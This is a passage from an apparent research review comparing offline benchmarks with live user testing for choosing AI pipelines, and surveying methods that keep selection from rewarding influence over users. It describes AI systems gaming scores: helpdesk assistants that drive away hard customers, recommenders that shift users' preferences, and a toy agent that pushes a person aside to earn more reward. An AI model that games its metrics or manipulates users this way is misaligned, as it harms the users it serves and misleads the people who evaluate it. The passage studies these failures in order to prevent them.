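In software, the gap between passing a test and doing the job is smaller but still large. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written code changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated a 68% approval rate as a perfect score. After that adjustment, the models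 still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. This second group matters for selection because a search that scores only test results does not favor tidy code. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, which the tests alone would not show. Across successive models, the automated scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks when only the best model of each period is counted.

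METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a real code change can also err by being too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in models' training data.

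METR's gap can be closed without live selection, because the maintainers reviewed stored changes and their verdicts are also a frozen score, though a more expensive one than automated tests. A team that pays for such reviews recovers some of this loss without rewarding any candidate for influencing users. The medical gap is harder to close this way because it arises in conversations whose course depends on what the chatbot says.

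Search and recommendation companies were studying how well offline metrics predict online performance before chatbots became common. Wang and colleagues did so for product ranking models in 2023, and Li and colleagues, whose formula at Meta reached an F1 of 81%, cite that work. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) compared offline scores with reader behavior for 183 older changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines on its readers. The scores were only weakly related to what readers did, even though both were measured precisely. Headlines are very different from helpdesk tickets, so this result is weak evidence of how well a support benchmark would do.

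### Behaviour that appears only with users

Some faults appear only after somebody has used a product for a while. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's teams, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The editor sometimes showed people a suggestion they had already ignored. In a live experiment, the teams kept the model the same and stopped the editor from doing this. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions and accepted about as many as before. A test that scores one suggestion at a time can't detect this fault, because the suggestion may be good and the problem is that the user has already seen it.

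A team could write a test for repeated suggestions once it knew about them, but discovering such problems is difficult, and teams usually use simulated users in place of real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Those that rated the agent often did so more generously than people.

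The choice of simulator also affects scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer, as much as AutoSaddler's entire gain on GAIA2. Compared with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A search that relies on simulated customers could therefore pick a pipeline that serves some real customers worse without its scores showing it.

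There is good evidence on the other side. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe a support agent at Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users. The agent answers customers who want to know where their new bank card is. The team worked like this:

1. Three analysts labelled past conversations for faults, such as failing to check the delivery data properly.
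2. The team tuned language models to detect the same faults. On unseen conversations, these judges agreed with the analysts between 73% and 89% of the time on the four faults for which the paper lists results.
3. Each new version of the agent went through the judges, and the team dropped the unpromising ones.
4. The rest went to 1% of customers, then to more, in A/B tests.

The live measure was a net promoter score, based on asking customers right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. Gupta and colleagues compare 11 versions, V0 to V10, and report a strong correlation between fewer offline faults and higher satisfaction. The two best, V8 and V10, reduced the offline fault rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37. V6 hardly improved on either measure.

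This is evidence that a fixed test can put versions of a support agent in roughly the right order, but it comes from only 11 versions of one agent, and every author worked at Nubank. Even a correlation of 0.8 across 11 versions would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.95. The versions also differed a great deal. V0 could only search a knowledge base and pass the customer to a person, while later versions could track parcels and send out a replacement card. Any reasonable test would rank an agent that can replace a lost card above one that can't. The team dropped versions that did badly offline, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of those.

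Across products, the size of an offline gain was a poor predictor of the live gain. Satisfaction with Nubank's agent for overdue loans rose by 40 points after its offline faults fell by only 3.5 points. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing frustrated customers to human staff, which resembles what helpdesk candidate B did with hard tickets. Such handoffs don't explain the card agent's improvement, because the share of customers it served without human help rose by 29 points.

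*A/B Agent* (2026) supports the same side. Its system proposes changes for a company to test on its users. An independent language model scored the proposals offline, and its correctness score correlated at 0.742 with the live test results. Given one proposal that helped and one that hurt, the score would rank the helpful one higher about 88% of the time.

The Copilot teams found much weaker agreement. They ran 20 full live experiments on candidates that had passed offline screening, and none of the links they examined between offline and live measures was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. On one set of recorded editing sessions, models with higher scores had more suggestions dismissed and only slightly more accepted, probably because they made more suggestions. The benchmark that best tracked dismissals used suggestions that earlier users had accepted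 or rejected. It predicts better partly because its labels record what people did, which also brings risks.

The size of the differences being compared partly reconciles these results. Nubank compared agents with very different abilities, while the Copilot teams compared finely tuned versions of the same model after offline tests had removed the weak ones. Meta's formula also did far better between model tiers than within one. Frozen tests seem good at detecting large differences, but after a search has been running for a while, most of the remaining candidates differ only slightly.

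### When changing the user is the purpose

An AI tutor fails if its pupils learn nothing, and an AI health coach fails if its clients walk no further than before. A frozen benchmark can score only the messages these pipelines send, not their effect on the people who receive them.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools who were working on mathematics on Eedi, an online learning platform. Some pupils got pre-written hints, and others chatted live with either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors supervised every message LearnLM sent. Pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem correctly after support from LearnLM than after support from a human tutor.

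No stored set of tutoring messages contains that outcome, because it depends on what a pupil can do afterwards on a different problem. A team could ask teachers to grade stored messages, which would weed out wrong or confusing ones. But expert tutors wrote the messages in one group and took responsibility for every message in the other, so a benchmark based on expert approval might give both groups full marks and miss the 5.5-point difference.

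The 5.5-point difference is uncertain. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,300 independent results per version, and 165 pupils could supply that many only by solving many problems each. The trial was reported as exploratory. The pupils also used LearnLM under close supervision, so the result does not carry over to a tutor working alone. Because the trial compared a model with people, not several pipelines with each other, it shows that a tutor's effect on pupils can be measured but not how much a search would gain by selecting pipelines by that effect.

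The loss was small for candidate D, the helpdesk assistant that taught its users, because teaching was secondary to its main purpose. A good tutor has a lot of performative power by design, so the earlier bound does not guarantee a small loss in tutoring.

### What a live search adds after an offline one

No published study seems to have run a frozen search and a live search on the same pipeline with the same budget. The closest evidence comes from offline searches that end with live tests, and the Copilot project is the best example. Its teams trained models in 208 reinforcement learning runs and tested 24 candidates live. They stopped four of these tests early, mostly because users were clearly worse off. In the second phase, ten candidates looked good enough offline to test live, and five of them significantly reduced the amount of suggested code that users kept for at least five minutes.

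The final candidate of that phase did better than its predecessor offline but, at first, worse in live use. Offline, it completed 82.3% of multi-line gaps in a coding test, against 75.9% for its predecessor. In the live test, without other changes, users kept 13.3% less suggested code after 30 seconds and dismissed 12.2% more suggestions. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because in the live test the predecessor worked alongside a second model that specialized in completions. The teams then made four changes to how the editor handles suggestions, including the one that hides ignored suggestions. With those changes, the drop in kept code was no longer significant and dismissals fell by 10.1%, though the fall in dismissals loses significance after correction for the 12 measures in the experiment.

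So a live stage can prevent a bad release and point to faults outside the model. It didn't find a better model here because the candidates all came from offline training. But the winner of Meta's email test was a message that the offline ranker had placed well down its list. Cursor says its live training adds small gains to an already good model. These are three different products, and the first two used the live stage to choose among candidates that an offline process had produced.

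Schultzberg shows how to work out how many changes need a live test. He treats each past change as a data point with an offline gain and a live gain, and fits the relationship between the two gains. A team can then release a change without a live test if its chance of doing no good is small enough, drop it if its chance of doing good is small enough, and run live tests on the rest.

His own illustration is a support agent with made-up figures. Offline gains vary between changes with a standard deviation of 2 points, and live gains with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true offline gain explains 60% of the variation in live gains, and the offline test has a standard error of 1 point. For a measured offline gain of x points, his model predicts

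live gain ≈ 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 around the prediction. If the team accepts a 5% risk of releasing something useless or harmful, the predicted gain must be at least 0.36, so x must be at least 3.8 points. Only about 7% of changes get that far. Another 2.5% are bad enough to drop, and the remaining 90% need a live test. A perfectly precise offline test would still leave 81%.

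That is a strong result, because a 60% link is better than most teams could hope for. The offline test is still useful for choosing which changes to test first. Schultzberg also shows that noise can make a weak link look weaker than it is. In the same example, a team that directly compared its noisy offline and live results would find a link of 24% instead of 60%. The live experiments at Copilot were noisy too, with margins of error of several percentage points either way, so the true agreement there may be better than it appeared.

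How users respond to a better version also affects whether a live test would change the decision. Hannah Li splits the live difference between two versions into their difference on the old requests and the change caused by the new version receiving different requests. The first part decides the ranking if it is larger than the second. Helpdesk candidate C beats A by 3 points on stored tickets, and its solve rate is 35 points higher on easy tickets than on hard ones. If C's good answers attracted more hard tickets, C would stay ahead of A until the share of hard tickets rose from 20% to 28.6% (an increase of 3/35). A team that expects a smaller shift can safely choose between the two offline.

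Live tests can also miss improvements. Li notes that users who learned not to ask the old version for something may not ask the new one either, so a short test would miss the improvement. A frozen set that includes such requests would show it on the first day.

Cheap fixed tests are also better for catching obvious breakage. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports that adding general rules to the prompt of a small model, which had to answer from documents and cite them, cut the number of stored cases it passed from 26 of 30 to 9. A live test would have caught a fall that large within a few dozen customers, but those customers would have received the bad answers.

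An experiment could settle how much a live search adds. It would look something like this:

1. Start an offline search, a live search and a combined search from the same pipeline, with the same model proposing edits and the same spending on computing.
2. Give each search the same number of customer conversations, say 100,000. The offline search receives them as logs from the original pipeline and can pay people to label them. The live search decides which candidate answers each one. The combined search spends half each way.
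3. Run each search several times, because a single search can end well or badly by luck, as HARBOR's did.
4. Randomly assign new customers to the original pipeline or to one of the winners, and keep them there for several months so that habits have time to change.
5. Phone a random sample a week after they contacted the helpdesk, including those who gave up, and ask whether the problem is solved. No search should have used this answer as its score.
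6. Run all the winners on the same stored tickets.

If the live winner leads both in the phone calls and on the stored tickets, the live search found better answers. If it leads only in the calls, it probably helped people in a way the tickets don't measure, as D would. If it leads on its own live score but not in the calls, it gamed that score.

The phone calls would be the main expense. With about 80% of problems solved, detecting a two-point difference takes 6,400 answered calls for each of the four groups, or 25,600 in all, and more if repeated searches give very different winners. A large company could afford that. The budget in step 2 also suggests which search would win. With 100,000 conversations, a live search can compare about four versions at a precision of one point, while an offline search can score dozens of candidates on a few hundred labelled tickets each. For an ordinary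 helpdesk, the offline search would probably win. For a tutor, the live search might win if it measured whether students solved a new problem, not whether they came back.

### Where the loss is small and where it is large

| Question about the pipeline | Small loss | Large loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the answer? | Software, or a person who can check it at once | A person who must describe the problem well and act on advice | One randomized medical trial, with 2024 models |
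| What counts as success? | A rule that captures the whole job, such as a correct format | Somebody's judgement of quality, when the test checks only function | 296 reviewed code changes; expert labels can recover much of it offline |
| How different are the candidates? | Very different in ability | Small variations on a good version | Nubank and Meta on one side, Copilot on the other |
| How often does one person use it? | Once | All day, so that repetition and habit matter | One live experiment on ignored suggestions |
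| Do better answers change what people ask? | Hardly | Enough to outweigh the offline lead | Theory and worked examples |
| Is the user meant to change? | No | Yes, as in tutoring | One exploratory trial with 165 pupils |

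## Methods that use live data without rewarding influence

Several methods are meant to measure from live use whether a pipeline's replies work, without rewarding the pipeline for changing its customers. Large companies already use a few of them, but researchers have tested the others only on simulated users or toy problems.

### A live test that can only reject

The simplest method is a veto. The team ranks its candidates on a frozen benchmark and tests the best one live. If the test shows harm, the team drops that candidate and tries the next. Otherwise it releases the candidate, however modest the live result. Customers' reactions can block a release, but they can't move a candidate up the ranking.

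Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, published in May 2026, shows how live tests can catch problems that offline tests miss. Spotify's teams screen changes offline, partly with AI judges, and then run A/B tests on those that pass. Only about 12% of its A/B tests end with the release of an improvement. The teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a measure they weren't trying to improve got worse, such as session length, crash rate or the share of users who stay. According to Spotify, offline tests had detected none of those problems.

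Spotify uses live data as more than a veto, though. Its teams also want the A/B test to confirm that a change brings the business result they hoped for. Afterwards they run the AI judges on the test data, check whether the version the judges scored higher also did better with users, and adjust the judges. Over time such judges will favour whatever keeps users listening, for good reasons or bad, as Meta's formula favours engagement.

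Even a pure veto selects a little. Suppose candidates' effects on return visits are normally distributed around the current version's, and the live test rejects the worst 10%. The ones that pass then raise return visits by 0.195 standard deviations on average. If return visits have a correlation of 0.5 with some unwelcome influence, as in the earlier calculation for Meta's test, each release adds about 0.1 standard deviations of that influence. Choosing the best of 20 candidates by live return visits would add 0.93, so the veto passes on roughly a tenth of the pressure. But the team applies it at every release. If each new version builds on the last, ten releases add about as much as one full live selection. A veto that rejected 42% of candidates would add 0.34 each time. (This assumes that the live test measures return visits exactly. Noise would weaken the effect.)

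A veto can also keep a bad pipeline in place. Suppose the helpdesk already uses B, the tiresome assistant, and C scores highest on the stored tickets. B's live score is 84.4% and C's is 83%, so a live test with about 11,000 tickets per version would probably show a drop, and the team would reject C.

This is another reason to reject candidates for crashes, wrong refunds or complaints about harm rather than for falling usage. An assistant that makes it hard to complain would still pass. The vetoes don't reward D's lessons, because D has to win on the stored tickets first.

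### Short tests on new users

Most influence takes time to affect outcomes, so a team can also stop measuring before it does. The team scores each candidate on one outcome soon after a customer's first contact, using only customers who have never interacted with that candidate. A short window isn't enough without new customers, as Krueger's single-round comparisons showed.

A helpdesk can get much the same protection by assigning each ticket, rather than each person, to a random candidate, so that all the candidates receive the same mix of tickets. If a share h of the tickets are hard, A, B and D each solve 0.9 − 0.5h of theirs and C solves 0.9 − 0.35h, so C scores highest for any h above zero. B still drives people away, but the other candidates lose those tickets too.

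Neither design measures slow effects, good or bad, so a tutor would get little or no credit for its lessons. New customers may also ask different questions from regular ones. Influence that works within a single conversation, such as talking a customer out of a refund, is still rewarded.

### Moving candidates between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which gives the benefit of a candidate's influence to other candidates. N learners train in N copies of the environment, and each learner moves to the next copy at every step. If N is larger than the number of steps between two rounds of the outer loop, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares scores.

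In the dilemma test, cooperating lowers a learner's reward by ½ now and adds 1 to the reward of whichever learner plays next in the same copy. Normally the same learner plays next, so it gains ½ overall. After a swap, a rival plays next, and the cooperator ends up 1½ behind it. The outer loop then tends to replace cooperators instead of copying them.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both simple tests to almost the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a small population of 10 learners compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run settled into cooperation any more.

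In the recommender simulation, moving recommenders between copies made no significant difference to how fast or how far readers changed. The 20 copies start with the same readers but grow apart, so the best recommender for one copy may be wrong for the next. When Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation, readers' interests drifted less at first because constant moving slowed the recommenders' learning. This improvement later reversed because moving made the recommenders more accurate in the long run, and accurate recommenders change readers more. Each recommender also returns to the same copy every few steps, so moving weakens the incentive to influence readers but doesn't remove it.

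A live version would have similar trouble. Suppose the helpdesk divides its customers into four regions and rotates four candidates among them weekly. Each candidate returns to a region after four weeks, and customers may well remember what they learned from D. In a fixed rotation, the same candidate would also follow D every time and benefit from what D had taught customers, so the team should shuffle the order. Customers would have to put up with a different assistant every week.

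### Estimating a candidate from old logs

A team can sometimes estimate how a candidate would do without releasing it, from logs of what an older system did. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The older system must have made its choices partly at random, and the team must know the probability of each choice. *Taming the Monster* (2014) gives the standard estimate, inverse propensity scoring:

V(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] / pᵢ

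For log entry i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the old system took, pᵢ is the probability that it would take that action, and rᵢ is the result. The candidate is π, and 1[…] equals 1 if the candidate would have taken the same action and 0 if not.

Suppose the old helpdesk sent a short answer to a random three quarters of its customers and guided steps to the rest. A solved ticket counts as 1.

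| Ticket | Old system's choice | Solved? | Candidate's choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer offline | Guided steps (p = 0.25) | Yes | Guided steps | 1 / 0.25 = 4 |
| Forgotten password | Short answer (p = 0.75) | Yes | Guided steps | 0 |
| Late refund | Short answer (p = 0.75) | No | Short answer | 0 |

The printer ticket counts four times because the old system gave guided steps to only one customer in four, so this customer also represents three others. The password ticket gets zero weight because nobody knows how guided steps would have worked there. The estimate is 4/3, or 133%, which is impossible for a success rate. The method is right on average over many logs, but with only three rows, a single large weight can dominate the estimate. A common correction divides by the sum of the matching rows' weights (4 + 1.33) instead of the number of rows, which gives 75%.

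*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in production. Netflix chooses which artwork each member sees for a film or series. It shows randomly chosen artwork to a small share of its traffic, records the exact probabilities, and scores new models on those logs before any A/B test. One new model was trained on five display formats at once and used the content of the images. On the logs it gained 5.7%, 1.7% and 1.1% on three formats and showed no change on the other two. In an A/B test of at least four weeks, it raised Netflix's main discovery measure by 0.127%. Models with only one of the two features gained at most 2.2% on any format in the logs and had no significant live gain. The log scores therefore ranked the right model first, but they give little indication of the size of the live gain, which Netflix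 measures differently.

Choosing replies at random and logging the results needs fewer customers than A/B testing because the same log can be used to evaluate many options. With two kinds of reply and ten kinds of ticket, there are 1,024 ways to assign a reply to each kind of ticket. One log can be used to score all of them, with about half the rows usable for each if the two replies were equally likely. An A/B test would need a separate group of customers for each assignment.

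A pipeline search is rarely like that, because its candidates usually contain a prompt or tool that the old system never used, so no row matches. Even if the old system had picked at random among 1,000 prompts, only one row in 1,000 would match any one of them. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) compare the sentences that prompts produce instead of the prompts themselves. If two prompts lead to nearly the same sentence, a click on one also counts as evidence about the other. They report a fivefold improvement in a test on film descriptions, but the test used simulated rewards, not real clicks.

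A team can also rerun a new pipeline on stored requests. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such replays with a small randomized experiment. The team uses the experiment's data to fit a function that predicts users' judgement from the request and the output, then replays each candidate on the stored requests and averages the predictions. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this gives the causal effect of choosing a model, assuming that the replayed outputs resemble ones that occurred in the experiment and that nothing hidden about the user affects the output. The second assumption generally fails in conversations with several rounds. Ordinary logs can't replace the experiment if users picked the model themselves, because their ratings may not reflect what other people would think. For example, someone who likes short summaries will pick a model known for them and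 rate it highly.

How much these estimates reward influence depends on which results the log records. If each entry covers one decision and a result soon after it, the situations all come from the old system and the candidate can't change them. The candidate's score then gains nothing from teaching customers or wearing them out, but it still gains from persuasion that works immediately, such as a misleading subject line.

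The evidence from real users of a language-model pipeline is thin. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used the logs of a health coach that seven students had tried, with 280 rated replies, to compare four rules for when the coach should use tools such as web search. Always using a tool came first on the weighted total but last on the unweighted objective score and second to last on satisfaction, so its lead depends on the weights. For users who knew little about health but had confidence in themselves, it did much worse than never using a tool, though that group may be only one or two of the seven students. Ozolcer and Bae also had to estimate the coach's probabilities from the logs, and they don't claim to measure long-term value.

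Measuring long-term value requires a log that follows each customer over many visits, with r as the total over all of them. By chance, some customers in the log got guided steps several times in a row and learned to describe their faults, while others got several curt replies and left. An estimate over whole histories includes the effects of such sequences in a candidate's score, so it rewards influence again.

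Scoring candidates on long logged histories is statistically hard for now, because a history's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the logged system chose each of ten replies with probability ½, a candidate with fixed choices matches on average one history in 1,024, and that history gets a weight of 1,024. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) offers an estimator that avoids the product. Better estimators of this kind would make old logs more useful, but the score would also reflect more of a candidate's influence.

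A team can even learn from logs how a forecast influences the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when this is possible. The log has to contain the forecasts. If a person's features fully determine their forecast, the team generally can't separate its effect from theirs, but some randomness in the forecasts is enough. The tutoring app's team could use such a log to predict how many students would pass after seeing a forecast the app had never shown them, which would help the team spot harm before release. But if the team used the same log to search for the forecast with the lowest loss, it would choose the same exaggerated forecast that live selection chooses, without releasing anything.

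### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, score a system only when its answer had no chance to influence anyone. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers questions about the future, such as how much profit a company will make. Occasionally, at random, the set-up hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. The reward is

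R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the answer. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which on average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it earns zero whenever it has any. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a diagram, in which no path runs from the actual world to the reward.

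Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. Repeated retraining on published results would move the forecast towards 10.5, which would come true after publication because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle instead keeps forecasting 6, with an error of 1.8.

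The method yields very little data because it scores only the forecasts it hides. A tutoring app that made 1,000 forecasts a day and hid 1% of them would get ten scored cases a day. The outcome must also be checkable, so if an oracle forecasts whether a treatment works, people have to carry out the treatment even after the forecast is erased. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the hidden forecast would then have to account for how people react to the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Every user gets an answer, but the quality of the result depends on the quality of the model.

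A helpdesk could use the method to test forecasts, for instance by comparing estimated and actual repair times for customers who never see the estimates. It can't test replies this way, because a reply can't help a customer who never reads it.

### Keeping part of the world at its default

Farquhar and colleagues let people read everything and change what the score counts. They mark part of the world as protected, such as users' tastes, because a system shouldn't use it as a means to an end. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the protected part had followed its default course:

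score(a) = E[ U(a, Z₀) ] instead of E[ U(a, Zₐ) ]

U is the result, Zₐ is the state the protected part would be in after action a, and Z₀ is the state it would be in after a default action. The method counts the action but not its effect on Z.

In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so the short path is worth 0 and the agent takes the long one.

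The agent does take the short path if the person is in the river for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this adaptability useful. In a pipeline, though, the same rule would let a new assistant benefit from a dependence that an earlier version caused by accident.

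A helpdesk can do a rough version of this with an ordinary A/B test. It sorts the live tickets into easy and hard, works out each candidate's success rate on each kind, and weights the rates by the mix that arrives under A (80% easy, 20% hard). B and D then score 80%, the same as A, and C scores 83%. The ranking is the same as on the frozen benchmark, but it comes from real customers, so the team can count repaired printers instead of grading replies. The sorting has to be good, because if B drives away the worst of the hard tickets, its success rate on the remaining hard ones goes up and B again gains from its influence.

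Over several visits the problem gets much harder, because experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. Today's conversation changes both what the customer asks next, which should count, and the customer's habits, which shouldn't. To separate the two, the team would need a customer who has had a month of D's replies but has the habits of someone who had a month of A's, and no such customer exists. In a simulation the designers can calculate the answer, but elsewhere they need extra assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default: simulate a policy the team trusts, assume a rule for how people change on their own, or keep the protected part at its current value.

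All three methods slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts in Krueger's news simulation and added less than 15% to the training time. Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but not their loyalty, because a site may fairly win loyalty with good service. A helpdesk that copied this choice would still reward B, which raises its score by losing customers. Designers have to decide what to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

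### Charging for changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, leave the path through users open and charge the system for using it. Their method works in three steps:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts how their preferences change.
2. Run the new recommender on simulated users from this model, and estimate the preferences they end up with.
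3. Score every recommended item three times: by the user's preferences at that moment, by the user's original preferences, and by the "natural" preferences that the user would have developed under random recommendations. Then add up the three scores.

A recommender that turns people into fans of something they used to dislike does well on current preferences and badly on the other two. The table shows results for simulated users, and both training and scoring used full knowledge of how those users change.

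| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalized recommender was bound to do well on the sum, because the sum was its training goal. The 30% drop in engagement under current preferences (from 7.49 to 5.28) is more informative. When Carroll and colleagues replaced full knowledge with the model learned from logs, the recommenders ranked in the same order. But the learned model estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36, so a team that relied on it would underestimate the harm.

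The researchers built these simulated users so that some preferences were easier to satisfy than others, which meant the long-term recommender could earn more reward by shifting users' preferences. Real users' preferences may not differ in this way, and they are harder to model. A penalty also discourages harmless changes unless the team lists them as safe. For a tutor, the natural course is what a pupil would learn from random lessons, so the penalty would count good teaching as a shift. And if influence raises engagement by more than the penalty subtracts, the system is still rewarded for it.

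No published study seems to have tested whether any of these methods stops a language-model pipeline from influencing its users, so the last column of the table lists the nearest evidence.

| Method | Influence blocked | Live information kept | Evidence from language-model pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live veto | Most of the reward, except for influence that helps a candidate avoid rejection | Whether a finalist does harm | Routine practice, but no measurement of influence |
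| Short tests on new users | Effects slower than the test | First reactions of real people | None on influence |
| Context swapping | Effects that fade before the candidate returns | Results from short stays with each group | None; simple learners only |
| Off-policy evaluation, one decision at a time | Later changes in users, but not instant persuasion | Real reactions to choices the old system sometimes made | Seven users of a health coach; stored summaries and code |
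| Counterfactual oracle | Anything that works through people reading the answer | Outcomes of forecasts that nobody saw | None; one small neural network |
| Path-specific objective | Effects through whatever the designers protect | Results of replies, with users held at their default | None; two simulations |
| Preference-shift penalty | None completely, but influence costs points | Logged choices, through a model of users | None; simulated users of a recommender |
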